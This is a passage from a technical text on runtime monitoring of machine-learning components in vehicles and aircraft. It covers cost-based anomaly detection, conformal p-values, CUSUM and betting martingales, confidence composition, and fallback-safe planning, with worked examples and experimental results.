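2. The planner calculates the cost of each sample at each future time step, which gives $M$ predicted costs per step.
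3. When that time arrives, the car calculates the observed cost from its current estimate of the scene.
4. The detector ranks the observed cost $c^*$ among the predicted costs, sorted from lowest to highest, and raises an alarm if

$$c^* \ge \hat c_{(M-n)}.$$

An alarm occurs when at most $n$ of the predicted costs are higher than the observed cost. With $n=0$, the observed cost must be at least as high as every predicted cost. The planner needs the samples and their costs anyway, so the extra calculation takes less than 0.1 milliseconds. It also requires no change to the predictor.

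Farid and colleagues define an anomaly as an observed cost in the top fraction $p$ of the predicted distribution, for example the top 5%. Since the detector has only $M$ samples from that distribution, it can misjudge where the observed cost lies. They prove limits on the probabilities of a false alarm and a missed anomaly:

$$\text{false alarm} \le \sum_{i=0}^{n}\binom{M}{i}p^i(1-p)^{M-i}, \qquad \text{missed anomaly} \le \sum_{i=n+1}^{M}\binom{M}{i}p^i(1-p)^{M-i}.$$

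If the observed cost is not in the top fraction $p$, each sample has a probability of at least $p$ of being higher. A false alarm requires at most $n$ of the $M$ samples to be higher, and the first sum is the highest probability that this happens. The argument for missed anomalies is the same with the inequalities reversed.

Suppose $p$ is 5% and $M$ is 59. With $n=0$, the limit on false alarms is 4.8%, but the limit on missed anomalies is 95.2%. With $n=6$, the limits are 97.3% and 2.7%. The two always add to 100%, so these formulas can't guarantee that both error rates are low. Farid and colleagues regard this as a limitation of their analysis, not of the detector. Both limits are for the worst case, an observed cost right at the cutoff, where the samples can't reliably show which side it is on. If most observed costs are far from the cutoff, both error rates can be low in practice.

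These guarantees cover only the error from a limited number of samples. They don't guarantee that the predicted distribution is correct or that a cost in its top 5% is dangerous. Even with a perfect predictor, the observed cost would fall in the top 5% about one time in twenty.

### How well the detector worked

Farid and colleagues tested the detector with Trajectron++ on 260 nuPlan driving scenarios, which contained 2,568 prediction periods. They labelled harmful prediction errors by hand, comparing plots of the true and predicted paths without looking at the planning costs. Only 3.5% of the periods contained a harmful error.

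They compared the detector with five others. A likelihood test raised an alarm when the predictor had given a low probability to what happened. Two statistical tests, the uniform and partial degradation tests, looked for shifts in the distribution of costs. A fourth detector used a limit on the time to collision, and the last used *reachability analysis*, which raised an alarm if a hostile driver could cause a crash. The table gives the results at the best threshold for each detector:

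| Detector | AUROC | False alarms | Missed failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farid and colleagues' detector | 0.946 | 8.4% | 7.9% |
| Partial degradation test | 0.932 | 18.5% | 5.8% |
| Uniform degradation test | 0.912 | 10.6% | 11.5% |
| Time to collision | 0.864 | 17.3% | 13.7% |
| Reachability analysis | 0.862 | 23.7% | 7.2% |
| Likelihood | 0.693 | 45.9% | 24.5% |

The likelihood test is the most similar to an ordinary OOD score, and it did worst by a wide margin. The three detectors that compare costs did best, which supports taking the downstream decision into account. The difference between the first two is small. Harmful errors were also rare, so a false alarm rate of 8.4% means about 208 false alarms, compared with about 83 correct ones.

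The thresholds in the table come from the same labelled data as the results. Farid and colleagues also set thresholds without any data, using only their formulas. The threshold designed to keep false alarms below 5% gave 3.4% false alarms but missed 28.8% of the harmful errors. The threshold designed to miss fewer than 5% of anomalies missed 13.9% of harmful errors, with 4.2% false alarms. Defining an anomaly as the top 5% of costs didn't match the human labels, and the best threshold corresponded to roughly the top 35%. Engineers would therefore need some labelled data to choose $p$ well.

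Farid and colleagues also ran the detectors on recordings of human drivers, none of which contained a collision. They had to use a simpler cost function because they didn't know what the drivers were trying to optimise. The likelihood test raised an alarm in 58.5% of 3,890 prediction periods, and the two versions of their own detector did so in 5.4% and 6.4%. Their alarms included one for a pedestrian who moved quickly towards the car when the predictor expected them to stand still.

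### Trusting the planner's costs

The detector relies on the planner's cost function to define danger. If that function has no term for a hazard, the hazard raises neither the predicted nor the observed cost. The detector also depends on the predictor's range of outcomes. If a vague predictor often includes near-collisions, a high observed cost can fall within the predicted range, so the detector may raise fewer alarms than it would with a precise predictor.

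Farid and colleagues assigned the hand labels without using the costs, and the detector still agreed with most of them, so the cost function captured much of what people considered harmful in those scenes. The method also works with any cost function in which higher values mean worse outcomes, so engineers could give the detector a separate one focused on safety. The detector would then no longer depend on the planner's choices, but this would require calculating a second set of costs.

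Neither answer helps when perception is wrong, because the observed cost is calculated from the car's estimate of the scene, not the scene itself. A pedestrian the perception module misses adds nothing to any cost. For the taxiing aircraft, the cost might be the estimated distance from the centre line. With the constant 2 m error, the predicted and observed costs would both settle at zero while the aircraft was 2 m off the line.

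## Setting alarm levels and combining alarms

To use a score as a check, engineers must choose the level at which it raises an alarm. The limits given earlier for judging whether a squared Mahalanobis distance of 22.5 is high assumed that normal messages follow a Gaussian distribution. Engineers can avoid this assumption by comparing each new score with scores from normal operation. They must then account for how often the system runs its checks, how rare real failures are, and how to combine evidence from successive messages and different interfaces.

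### From a score to a p-value

The *calibration set* contains $n$ messages from normal operation that the engineers did not use to fit the score. Let $s_1,\dots,s_n$ be their scores and $s$ the score of a new message. The *conformal p-value* is

$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{i : s_i \ge s\}}{n+1},$$

where # counts the calibration messages that score at least as high as the new one. If there are 999 calibration messages and four of them do, $p$ is 0.005. A system that raises an alarm whenever $p \le \alpha$ has a false-alarm probability of at most $\alpha$ for a normal message.

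This guarantee requires the new message to be exchangeable with the calibration messages. Its score is then equally likely to take any of the $n+1$ places in the ranking, and with $n=999$ only 10 of the 1,000 places give a p-value of 0.01 or less. The guarantee holds for any score, but a poor score will miss most failures. Unlike the conformal intervals in the previous section, it doesn't require true positions.

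The 1s in the formula count the new message itself. Koutsoukos, in *Assurance Monitoring in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, leaves them out and uses the fraction of calibration scores that are at least as high as the new message's score. The difference is small for large $n$, but without the 1s, a message that scores higher than the whole calibration set gets a p-value of exactly zero and triggers an alarm at any limit. A normal message scores that high with probability $1/(n+1)$.

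The 1% rate is an average over all the calibration sets the engineers might have collected. With 999 messages, the true rate for a single set has a standard deviation of about 0.3 percentage points. Exchangeability depends on how the engineers collect the data. At ten messages a second, 999 consecutive messages cover only 100 seconds of one run in one kind of light. One message from each of 999 runs would represent normal operation much better.

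A conformal p-value computed from $n$ calibration messages cannot be smaller than $1/(n+1)$. With 999 calibration messages, the earlier message (3, 7.5) would almost certainly get this minimum, 0.001, as would any message that scores higher than all 999.

### False alarms at ten messages a second

Suppose a system checks each of four interfaces ten times a second. It runs 144,000 checks an hour, so a false-alarm rate of 1% gives 1,440 expected false alarms an hour. Neighbouring messages are usually similar, so these alarms would come in bursts. Even if every burst lasted a full second, or ten checks, there would be 144 bursts an hour.

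To average one false alarm in 100 hours, the system could raise only one per 14.4 million checks. With $n$ calibration points, the p-value can't fall below $1/(n+1)$, so each interface would need over 14 million points. Recording them would take 400 hours of normal operation, and many of the points would be nearly identical.

Engineers can reach such low rates with less data if they assume a shape for the distribution of scores. For the two-number message, the Gaussian model puts the limit at a squared distance of 33. But the model must then be accurate for events much rarer than any in the data, and real scores often have more extreme values than a Gaussian predicts.

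### When real failures are rare

A low false-alarm rate doesn't mean that most alarms are real. Let $\pi$ be the share of messages that are harmful, $d$ the probability that the check detects a harmful message and $a$ its false-alarm rate. The probability that an alarm is real is

$$\Pr(\text{harmful} \mid \text{alarm}) = \frac{d\,\pi}{d\,\pi + a\,(1-\pi)}.$$

If one message in 10,000 is harmful, and the check detects 95% of harmful messages with a false-alarm rate of 5%, about 0.2% of its alarms are real. In 10,000 messages, it raises about 500 false alarms and one real one. Perfect detection would hardly change this share, but reducing the false-alarm rate to 0.01% would make about half of the alarms real.

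Cai and Koutsoukos (2022), in *Real-time out-of-distribution detection in cyber-physical systems with learning-enabled components*, warn that detection from a single input may raise so many false alarms that they interfere with the system's operation. Uber built in the one-second delay before braking because of the same concern. One remedy is to wait for evidence from more than one message before raising an alarm.

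### Adding up evidence over time

The *cumulative sum* (CUSUM) keeps a running total of how far the scores exceed an allowance $\delta$:

$$S_t = \max(0,\; S_{t-1} + s_t - \delta),$$

and the system raises an alarm when $S_t$ exceeds a threshold $\tau$. During normal operation, most scores are below $\delta$ and the total keeps returning to zero. If scores rise even moderately and stay high, the total grows.

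Suppose dim light makes TaxiNet's estimates more variable, so that the average squared distance rises from 2 to 5. With the single-message limit of 33, only about one message in 730 would trigger an alarm, so the average wait would be 73 seconds. A CUSUM with $\delta = 3.5$ and $\tau = 43$ would detect the dim light after about 3 seconds, because its total would rise by an average of 1.5 with each message. If the messages are independent and Gaussian, it raises false alarms no more often than the single-message limit.

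Three seconds may still be too long, because the aircraft can use up its 1.5 m allowance in less than two. Lowering $\tau$ shortens the delay but causes more false alarms. A very strange message still triggers an alarm at once, because any score above 46.5 takes the total from zero past the threshold.

Correlated messages are a bigger problem for the CUSUM than for a single-message check. About 1% of normal messages have a squared distance above 9. If the camera's view hardly changes for a second, ten messages in a row might score 9 and add 55 to the total, so that one mildly unusual view causes a false alarm. Engineers therefore have to choose $\tau$ from recordings of whole normal runs, because a formula that assumes independent messages will give too low a value.

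### Betting against normal operation

Another way to add up evidence is to treat the test as a bet that something is wrong. If messages are exchangeable, their p-values behave like independent random numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1. A gambler starts with a wealth of 1 and multiplies it after each message by

$$\varepsilon\, p^{\,\varepsilon-1}, \qquad 0<\varepsilon<1.$$

This factor averages exactly 1 when the p-values are evenly spread, so the gambler can't expect to gain during normal operation. This makes the wealth a *martingale*, a process whose expected next value equals its current value. With $\varepsilon = 0.5$, a p-value of 0.01 multiplies the wealth by 5, and a p-value of 0.5 multiplies it by 0.71. Ten messages in a row with a p-value of 0.05 multiply it by 3,125, although none of them would trigger an alarm on its own at the 1% limit.

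A gambler in a fair game who starts with 1 has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching 100. If a monitor's score behaves like the gambler's money while inputs are in distribution, a monitor that raises an alarm at 100 has at most a 1% chance of ever raising a false alarm, however long it runs. This is a much stronger guarantee than a 1% false alarm rate per message.

The drawback is that the gambler loses money while nothing is wrong. With $\varepsilon=0.5$, wealth typically shrinks by 18% per message and falls to about four billionths of its starting value after 100 normal messages. It then takes 30 messages with a p-value of 0.05 to reach 100, compared with 6 from the start. Practical monitors avoid this delay by restarting the bet or using only recent messages.

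Koutsoukos and colleagues at Vanderbilt University built two monitors of this kind for camera images. To avoid choosing $\varepsilon$, both average the wealth over all its possible values:

$$M = \int_0^1 \prod_{i=1}^{N} \varepsilon\, p_i^{\,\varepsilon-1}\, d\varepsilon.$$

One monitor uses a variational autoencoder, which can reconstruct the same image in several slightly different ways. Each of $N$ reconstructions gives an error and a p-value. A CUSUM then adds up the resulting values of $M$ from image to image. Because the $N$ p-values come from the same image, an unusual but harmless image can lower all of them at once.

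The other monitor uses a network trained to map normal images close to a fixed point, and its score is the distance from that point. It computes $M$ from the last $N$ images. Koutsoukos explains that without this sliding window, $M$ would keep growing even during normal operation, because consecutive images are correlated. The method treats images within a short window as exchangeable, assuming that the camera takes images quickly relative to the vehicle's motion and that they differ mainly by noise. Koutsoukos acknowledges that the p-values may not be independent or evenly spread. If they are not, the 1% guarantee no longer applies, and engineers have to tune the threshold on recorded data.

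Results with these monitors are promising but come from limited tests. On airport images supplied by Boeing, a combination of the two networks trained on aircraft and ground vehicles detected images of people as unfamiliar with an AUROC of about 0.85. Cai and Koutsoukos tested a simulated emergency braking system in which one network estimates the distance to an obstacle and a learned controller applies the brakes. They trained the distance network in little or no rain and then increased the rain, which changed the images but not the road's grip. The monitors detected the change in less than a second, with very few false alarms. At the simulated speeds of 90 to 100 km/h, the car travels 25 to 28 m in one second, and it started only about 100 m from the obstacle.

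Cai and Koutsoukos also reduced irrelevant alarms by weighting each part of an image by how much it affects the guarded network's output. For example, badly reconstructed roadside leaves add little to the score if the distance estimate doesn't depend on them.

### Learning what to bet on

All the tests so far require engineers to choose a score in advance, but they don't know what will change. Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting*, let the monitor learn the score while it runs. Before each new message $X_t$ arrives, the monitor uses earlier messages to guess when a change might have happened and trains a classifier $f_t$ to separate the messages before and after that time. It then compares the classifier's output for the new message with its average over $m$ calibration messages $Z_i$:

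$$r_t = f_t(X_t) - \frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m f_t(Z_i), \qquad M_t = (1+M_{t-1})(1+\lambda r_t).$$

Here $M_t$ is the wealth and $\lambda$ is the size of the bet, which was 0.5 in the experiments. If the classifier gives the new message 0.9 and the calibration messages average 0.4, the wealth grows by 25%. Adding 1 to $M_{t-1}$ at every step provides a fresh stake, so losses during normal operation don't prevent the monitor from detecting a later change.

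The monitor raises an alarm when $M_t$ reaches $1/\alpha$. In a fair game, the expected wealth can't exceed the total amount staked, which is one unit per message, so the average number of messages before a false alarm is at least $1/\alpha$. The game is only approximately fair because the monitor estimates the normal average from a finite calibration set, so the proof applies in the limit as $m$ grows. In simulations, Zhou and colleagues found that 30 calibration messages were usually enough.

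The tests used restaurant reviews, photographs of birds and medical notes drafted by an AI system. In the reviews, the share that mentioned the restaurant's atmosphere rose from 52% to 88%. At the same false-alarm level, monitors that learned from the data detected the changes faster than monitors with a fixed score. For the reviews, the fastest monitor used a language model to propose yes-or-no questions, such as whether a review mentions the atmosphere. Operators could also see from the questions what had changed.

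In the medical notes case, the supplier of the upstream module updated its model and disclosed little beyond the date. The monitors detected the change from doctors' edits to the drafts, but the doctors considered the new drafts better. Like the earlier checks, these monitors detect a change but don't show whether it is harmful.

The method suits slow streams of text better than a control loop. Zhou and colleagues assume that observations are independent, which successive camera frames are not. They simulated average gaps between false alarms of up to 10,000 messages, or about 17 minutes at ten messages a second. The language-model version took a median of 27 minutes to process a stream of at most a few hundred items.

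### Monitoring losses instead of messages

If engineers can get some correct answers during operation, they can test directly for harm. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, track a model's average loss since deployment and raise an alarm when it has clearly risen by more than a tolerance $\epsilon$. At each step, the monitor receives a few messages with true labels and more without. A second model guesses the missing labels, and the monitor estimates the loss as

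$$\hat R = \eta\,\bar\ell_{\text{guessed}}^{\,\text{unlabelled}} + \Big(\bar\ell_{\text{true}}^{\,\text{labelled}} - \eta\,\bar\ell_{\text{guessed}}^{\,\text{labelled}}\Big).$$

Each $\bar\ell$ is an average loss over either the labelled or the unlabelled messages, computed with either true or guessed labels. The bracket corrects for errors in the guesses, so the estimate is right on average even if the second model is bad. A good second model makes the estimate more precise. The weight $\eta$ controls how much the estimate relies on the guesses, and the monitor can use past data to adjust it.

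The monitor computes a lower bound $L_t$ on the average loss since deployment and an upper bound $U_0$ on the normal loss, and raises an alarm when $L_t > U_0 + \epsilon$. With a chosen probability, both bounds hold at all times, which limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm. In most of the experiments, Zhang and colleagues set this limit at 25%, which is loose for a safety system.

The tests used one labelled and 15 unlabelled examples per step. In an image test with gradually increasing noise, the average loss crossed the permitted level at step 600. The new monitor raised an alarm at about step 760, and a monitor that used only the true labels did so at about step 800. A monitor that used no labels never raised an alarm. In a test on a question-answering language model, the loss crossed the level at step 280, the new monitor raised an alarm at about step 500, and the monitor that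 used only true labels did so at about step 530. Guessing the labels with GPT-4.1 instead of a small model shortened the average time to the alarm from 509 to 450 steps.

The guessed labels therefore save some time, but most of the delay remains. Averaging over the whole period since deployment adds more. Suppose a module sends ten messages a second and errs on 5% of them for the first hour after deployment, then on 50%. With a tolerance of 5 percentage points, the average takes 7.5 minutes after the change to cross the permitted level, even if the monitor has the correct label for every message.

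True labels are also scarce at most interfaces. For TaxiNet, engineers could survey the true position for a sample of recorded images each day and detect a gradual decline. In radio communication, which Zhang and colleagues also tested, the transmitter regularly sends symbols the receiver already knows, and these serve as labels. Some systems could do the same by passing test inputs with known answers through the upstream module.

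| Method | What it limits | Labels needed | Main condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conformal p-value | False-alarm rate per message | None | New and calibration messages are exchangeable |
| Conformal martingale | Chance of ever raising a false alarm | None | P-values are independent and evenly spread |
| Monitoring by betting | Average time to a false alarm, for a large calibration set | None | Messages are independent |
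| Prediction-powered risk monitoring | Chance of ever raising a false alarm about a higher loss | Some at every step | Labelled messages are typical of their time step |

### Single messages and windows

A simpler way to use several messages is to test whether a fixed number of them, called a window, differ as a group from the reference set. Almansour and Tonguz (2026), in *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models*, compared this with single-image checks using three open-source software libraries. They trained classifiers on one collection of aerial photographs and tested them on others. The smallest network's accuracy fell from 98.2% to 84.4% on a collection called UC Merced.

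The single-image checks were fast but weak, with six methods taking 0.15 to 3.7 milliseconds per image and reaching an AUROC of 0.71 to 0.77. The Mahalanobis distance had the highest AUROC but was the slowest. At a limit that classified 95% of one collection correctly, the methods misclassified 83% to 88% of the other. This error rate overstates the harm, because the network still labelled most of the unfamiliar images correctly, and an alarm on those would have served little purpose.

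The window tests generally detected the shift better, and their results improved as the window grew from 16 to 32 and 64 images. In this comparison, the Cramér–von Mises test did consistently well even with 16 images, while another test needed far more. Results varied between networks and image collections, so engineers have to repeat the comparison on their own data. Almansour and Tonguz measured only computing time, not the time needed to fill a window. At ten messages a second, a window of 16 messages takes 1.6 seconds to fill, and a window of 64 takes 6.4 seconds.

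Larger windows also hide isolated errors. Suppose one message has a squared distance of 22.5 and the others average 2. In a window of 16, the average rises to 3.3, which is 2.6 standard errors above normal. In a window of 64, it rises to only 2.3, or 1.3 standard errors above normal, which is easily mistaken for chance. Engineers can set a very high limit on single messages to catch gross faults and also use a window or CUSUM to catch smaller changes that last.

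### Combining checks from different interfaces

The simplest way to combine checks is to raise an alarm when any one of them does. The system's false-alarm rate is then at most the sum of the individual rates, so engineers can divide the permitted rate among the interfaces. Requiring two checks to agree reduces false alarms but misses any failure that only one check can detect.

Zhou and colleagues combine two betting-based monitors by averaging their wealth, and show that the average keeps the same false-alarm guarantee without assuming the monitors are independent. Engineers could average the wealth from four interfaces in the same way, provided each bet remains fair given the history of all four. If only one interface shows a problem, its wealth has to reach about four times the usual threshold to raise an alarm.

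These rules combine evidence that something is unusual, but engineers usually want to know whether the system is still safe. If they have proved it safe under certain assumptions, they can estimate the probability that all the assumptions hold. Suppose the proof for the taxiing aircraft relies on three assumptions: the position estimate is accurate, the steering responds as modelled, and the aircraft started within the permitted area. Each assumption has its own monitor, which reports 90% confidence that the assumption holds.

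If three assumptions each hold with probability 0.9 and are independent, the probability that all three hold is $0.9^3 = 0.729$. Without independence, it can be anywhere from 0.7 to 0.9. It is 0.7 if no two assumptions ever fail together, because the three 10% chances of failure then add up. It is 0.9 if all three always fail together, for example because of a shared fault. The product is close to the worst case, while the average of the three confidences, 0.9, is the best case.

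Dependence is more dangerous when safety requires only one of several assumptions to hold, as with redundant sensors. If two sensors each work with probability 0.9 and fail independently, both fail with probability 0.01. If they always fail together, for example because the same fog disables both, that probability is 0.1, ten times as high as it would be under independence.

### The CoCo framework

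Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues (2021), in *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions*, turn this idea into a method called CoCo, which has three steps:

1. Prove that the system is safe under explicit assumptions, and write the condition for safety as a logical formula, such as "$A_1$ and $A_2$".
2. Build a monitor for each assumption that outputs the probability that it holds, and calibrate the monitor on recorded data.
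3. Combine the monitors' outputs with a function that suits the formula.

When two assumptions must both hold and their monitors output confidences $M_1$ and $M_2$, the two simplest functions for combining them are the product $M_1M_2$ and the weighted average $w_1M_1+w_2M_2$. The weighted average gives more weight to the monitor whose output varies less. Neither function needs data from running both monitors together, so separate teams can develop the monitors.

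Ruchkin and colleagues prove limits on the *expected calibration error*, the average gap between the stated confidence and how often the assumptions really hold. Let $e_1$ and $e_2$ be the largest calibration errors of the two monitors, $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$ the standard deviations of their outputs, and $w$ the larger of the two weights. The limits are

$$\text{product:}\quad \max\!\big[4e_1e_2,\; \sigma_1\sigma_2 + e_1+e_2+e_1e_2\big],$$

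$$\text{average:}\quad e_1+e_2+\max\!\big[e_1e_2,\; w-e_1e_2\big].$$

If both monitors are within 0.05 and their outputs have a standard deviation of 0.2, the limit is 0.14 for the product and 0.60 for an equally weighted average. The limit for the average is never below 0.5, so it guarantees very little. Both results cover only two assumptions, which must be independent given the combined confidence.

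Overconfidence matters more than the average error because it causes missed failures. Ruchkin and colleagues also bound how far the product can overstate the true probability, and this bound is 0.30 when both monitors are within 0.05. They prove no such bound for the average of the two monitors' values, because a high value from one can hide an arbitrarily low value from the other.

A system can remain safe after an assumption fails, so an alarm about a failed assumption may be unnecessary. The last part of the theory shows that the expected error in predicting safety from the assumptions is at most $e_{\text{model}} + e_{\text{assume}} + e_{\text{monitor}}$. The first two terms limit how often safe behaviour falls outside the model or the assumptions, and the third is the calibration error of the combined monitor. If many safe runs violate the assumptions, even a perfect monitor of those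 assumptions will predict safety badly.

### Two tests of CoCo

Ruchkin and colleagues tested the method on two simulated systems with neural network controllers. In the first, a car with a weak engine must build up speed on one hill to reach the top of another within 110 steps. One monitor estimates whether the starting position and sensor noise are within the range covered by the proof. The other tests whether the last six observations fit the model of the car's motion. The car can fail because its starting conditions are unsuitable or because the hill is steeper than the model assumes. The data came from 2,002 runs.

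The second system is an underwater vehicle that inspects a pipeline and must stay between 10 and 50 m from it for the next 30 seconds. One monitor estimates whether the vehicle's position and heading are in the safe region, and the other tests whether its recent motion fits the model. In a third of the 194 runs, a fin could stick and limit how sharply the vehicle turned.

The table shows how well each confidence predicted whether the system would be safe. Here the AUROC compares safe cases with unsafe ones.

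| Confidence used | Car: AUROC | Car: calibration error | Underwater vehicle: AUROC | Underwater vehicle: calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State monitor alone | 0.70 | 0.29 | 0.80 | 0.11 |
| Motion monitor alone | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.66 | 0.24 |
| Product | 0.78 | 0.13 | 0.82 | 0.11 |
| Weighted average | 0.74 | 0.22 | 0.81 | 0.19 |
| Logistic regression | 0.76 | 0.13 | 0.83 | 0.08 |
| Bayesian estimate | 0.76 | 0.33 | 0.92 | 0.14 |

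The product did better than the average on every measure, as the theory suggests. It was also clearly better than either monitor alone for the car, but only slightly better than the state monitor for the underwater vehicle. Logistic regression and the Bayesian estimate have the advantage of learning from data in which both monitors ran together. The Bayesian estimate had the highest AUROC for the underwater vehicle but the worst calibration for the car.

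The assumptions themselves were good predictors of safety. When at least one failed, the car succeeded only 18% of the time, and the underwater vehicle remained safe only 6% of the time. Most of the remaining error therefore came from the monitors and how their outputs were combined.

Engineers can make the monitors more cautious by penalising overconfidence more heavily during calibration. For the underwater vehicle, this removed the product's overconfidence, which had been as high as 0.18, but raised the average calibration error from 0.11 to 0.31. For the car, the product's overconfidence stayed at about 0.18, because the motion monitor was still overconfident when it reported 90% or more.

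Calibrated confidence would let engineers set the alarm level according to how harmful each kind of mistake is, as in the earlier pedestrian example, where the car should brake for any probability above 0.1%. Monitors with average errors of 8 to 33 percentage points are too inaccurate for a threshold that low. Ruchkin and colleagues suggest using the combined confidence as an early warning and leaving the final safety judgement to something else.

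## Responding to an alarm

An alarm improves safety only if the system acts on it. Uber's car sounded its alert 0.2 seconds before the crash in Tempe, which left no time to respond. Engineers have to decide in advance what the system will do after each alarm and make sure that it will still have enough time and space to do it.

### Six responses, roughly in order of cost

The simplest response is to run the upstream module again. TaxiNet needs a new image for this, because rerunning it on the same one would repeat the estimate. An image taken half a second later may be free of the glare that caused the problem. Similarly, a planner can propose another subgoal after a check rejects the first. Retrying fails if the cause persists, and the aircraft rolls 2.5 m during the half-second wait.

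The system can also switch to another source, such as the satellite receiver in the earlier example. The receiver's error of up to 2 m is too large to keep the aircraft within 1.5 m of the line, but it may be small enough to keep the aircraft on the runway. Engineers usually choose the best source as the main one, so backups tend to be worse.

A system can act more cautiously by continuing to use the suspect messages with a larger safety margin, as Miao and colleagues' controller did. This works only if the true state lies within the margin.

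A module can also abstain, meaning it returns no answer. A program that sorts customer messages can leave a doubtful one in a queue for hours, but a steering module can't abstain for long because the aircraft keeps moving.

Handing over to a person brings in knowledge the system lacks, but the person needs time to understand the situation and may not be watching, like the operator in the Uber car. The burden on the person also grows with the number of alarms, including false ones.

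Stopping ends the task, and it is safe only in some places. On an empty runway, it may be less disruptive than calling a person. A car that stops in a traffic lane blocks it, and a drone that loses its position estimate can't hover in place, because the wind carries it away.

### How much time a response has

Let $t_d$ be the detection delay and $t_f$ the time from the alarm until the fallback takes effect. Let $t_r$ be the time from the start of the problem until no safe recovery remains, which is the last moment at which the fallback would still work. The response succeeds only if

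$$t_d + t_f < t_r.$$

For a car at speed $v$ that can brake at $a$, with an obstacle at distance $D$, the last safe moment to start braking is

$$t_r = \frac{D - v^2/2a}{v}.$$

At 15 m/s, the car needs 22.5 m to stop if it brakes at 5 m/s². If detection and brake response together take 0.3 seconds, it travels 4.5 m before braking begins, so it needs 27 m in total. It would stop 3 m short of an obstacle 30 m away, but would hit one 25 m away at about 4.5 m/s.

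Small changes in the assumptions can greatly change the stopping distance. If detection takes 3 seconds, as with the CUSUM in the earlier example, and the brakes respond at once, the car needs 67.5 m to stop. If rain halves the braking force, it needs 49.5 m even with the 0.3-second delay. If the car has already slowed to 7.5 m/s on a dry road, it needs less than 8 m. Slowing down at the first weak sign of trouble therefore leaves time for a slower and more reliable check.

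If a taxiing aircraft rolls at 5 m/s, points 10° off the line and can brake at 2 m/s², it travels 6.25 m while braking and drifts 1.1 m sideways. It has to start braking within half a second to stay within 1.5 m of the line, but has more than 5 seconds if the limit is 6 m. The 3-second CUSUM is too slow for the first limit but fast enough for the second.

### A planner that always keeps a way out

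These calculations assume a safe fallback exists when the alarm comes, which may not be true. A drone that lands as soon as its vision fails could come down on a busy road. *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone, 2023) changes the planner so that it always has a safe fallback available.

Their method builds on *model predictive control* (MPC). At each time step, an MPC controller uses a model of the vehicle's motion to plan several steps ahead, carries out only the first step, then plans again from the new position. The fallback-safe version also needs a *fallback measurement* $y$ that stays accurate even when perception fails, such as the vehicle's speed or orientation from internal sensors. This measurement doesn't contain enough information to do the whole task, so the vehicle still needs the perception network.

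The vehicle can't stay safe everywhere with so little information, but it can in some places. A *recovery set* $X_R$ is a set of safe states in which a simple policy $\pi_R$ can keep the vehicle using only $y$:

$$f(x, \pi_R(y), w) \in X_R \quad \text{for every } x \in X_R \text{ and every disturbance } w,$$

where $f$ is the vehicle's motion and $w$ is a disturbance such as wind, up to a known limit. A drone that has landed in a field with its motors off is in such a set. It needs no obstacle detector to avoid a collision in mid-air.

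Engineers also choose an error bound within which they consider the perception network reliable. A wide bound makes the vehicle more cautious in normal operation, and a narrow one triggers the fallback more often. The controller then repeats four steps:

1. Compute a normal plan for the task and a fallback plan that uses only $y$.
2. Check the fallback plan against every perception error within the bound and every permitted disturbance. In all cases, it must keep the vehicle safe and end in the recovery set.
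3. Require both plans to start with the same action, and carry out that action.
4. If there is no alarm at the next time step, start again. If there is one, follow the rest of the fallback plan from the previous time step, and then the recovery policy.

The vehicle can switch plans because the normal plan and the fallback plan start with the same action. The controller computes the fallback before any alarm, so when an alarm sounds, the vehicle has just carried out the fallback's first step and can continue with the second. It doesn't have to use a possibly unreliable estimate to find an escape.

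The check in step 2 affects normal driving too. Suppose the aircraft has to stay within 6 m of the line, the fallback is to brake in a straight line, and the network's error bound is 1.3 m and 7°. The network reports that the aircraft is 3 m from the line and heading 10° away from it. In the worst case, the aircraft is at 4.3 m and 17°, and with the braking from the earlier example it would drift another 1.8 m and stop 6.1 m from the line. The planner therefore has to slow the aircraft or turn it back before it reaches this position.

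Sinha and colleagues prove that the vehicle always stays within its limits if the planner finds a valid pair of plans at the start, there is no alarm at that moment, and the perception error stays within the bound at every step before the alarm. The proof therefore requires the alarm to sound by the first estimate whose error exceeds the bound.

### Calibrating the alarm on failures

While the conformal p-values in the previous section used normal messages to limit false alarms, Sinha and colleagues use recorded failures to limit missed failures. They run the system in the new conditions with the true state available, and from each run they keep only the OOD score at the first step where the perception error exceeds the bound. Because successive scores within a run depend on each other, keeping one score from each independent run makes the set of scores independent.

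Let $a_1,\dots,a_n$ be the scores from the runs with a fault and $a$ a new score. Leaving out a random rule for ties, the monitor raises an alarm if

$$\frac{\#\{i : a_i > a\} + 1}{n+1} \le 1-\delta.$$

With 99 recorded faults and $\delta = 5\%$, this means an alarm whenever the new score is at least as high as the fifth-lowest fault score. The chance that a fault occurs without an alarm by its first step is at most

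$$\delta + \frac{1}{n+1} + \mathrm{TV}(P, P').$$

The last term is the *total variation distance* between the distribution of faults in the calibration runs and the distribution in use, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two give to the same event. It is zero if the conditions have the same distribution and the calibration runs used the same planner and a supervisor that triggered the fallback as soon as the true error exceeded the bound. The chance that the vehicle ever breaks its limits is then at most the same expression.

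The guarantee holds for any OOD score, but a poor score leads to more false alarms. If the calibration runs included many faults like the constant 2 m error, whose images look normal, the alarm level would have to fall until normal images triggered it too. The method also needs at least 20 recorded faults for a total risk of 5%, because with fewer it raises an alarm all the time. If the aircraft meets a kind of weather that the calibration runs didn't include, the last term could be large, and nobody can calculate it in advance.

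### Tests on a drone and an aircraft

Two of the tests used a simulated drone that moved in a vertical plane and had a perfect monitor. In the first, the drone was landing by camera when its vision failed. It aborted the landing and flew up into open space when controlled by the fallback-safe planner, but crashed when controlled by an ordinary planner that assumed reliable perception.

In the second test, the drone had to cross a strip of ground where landing was unsafe, such as a road. The fallback-safe planner first kept a landing spot on the near side within reach, slowed down, and crossed only when it had found a way to land on the far side. A planner that looked for a fallback only after the failure had to crash-land on the strip. These tests show why the planner has to prepare a fallback before a failure, but they don't measure detection performance.

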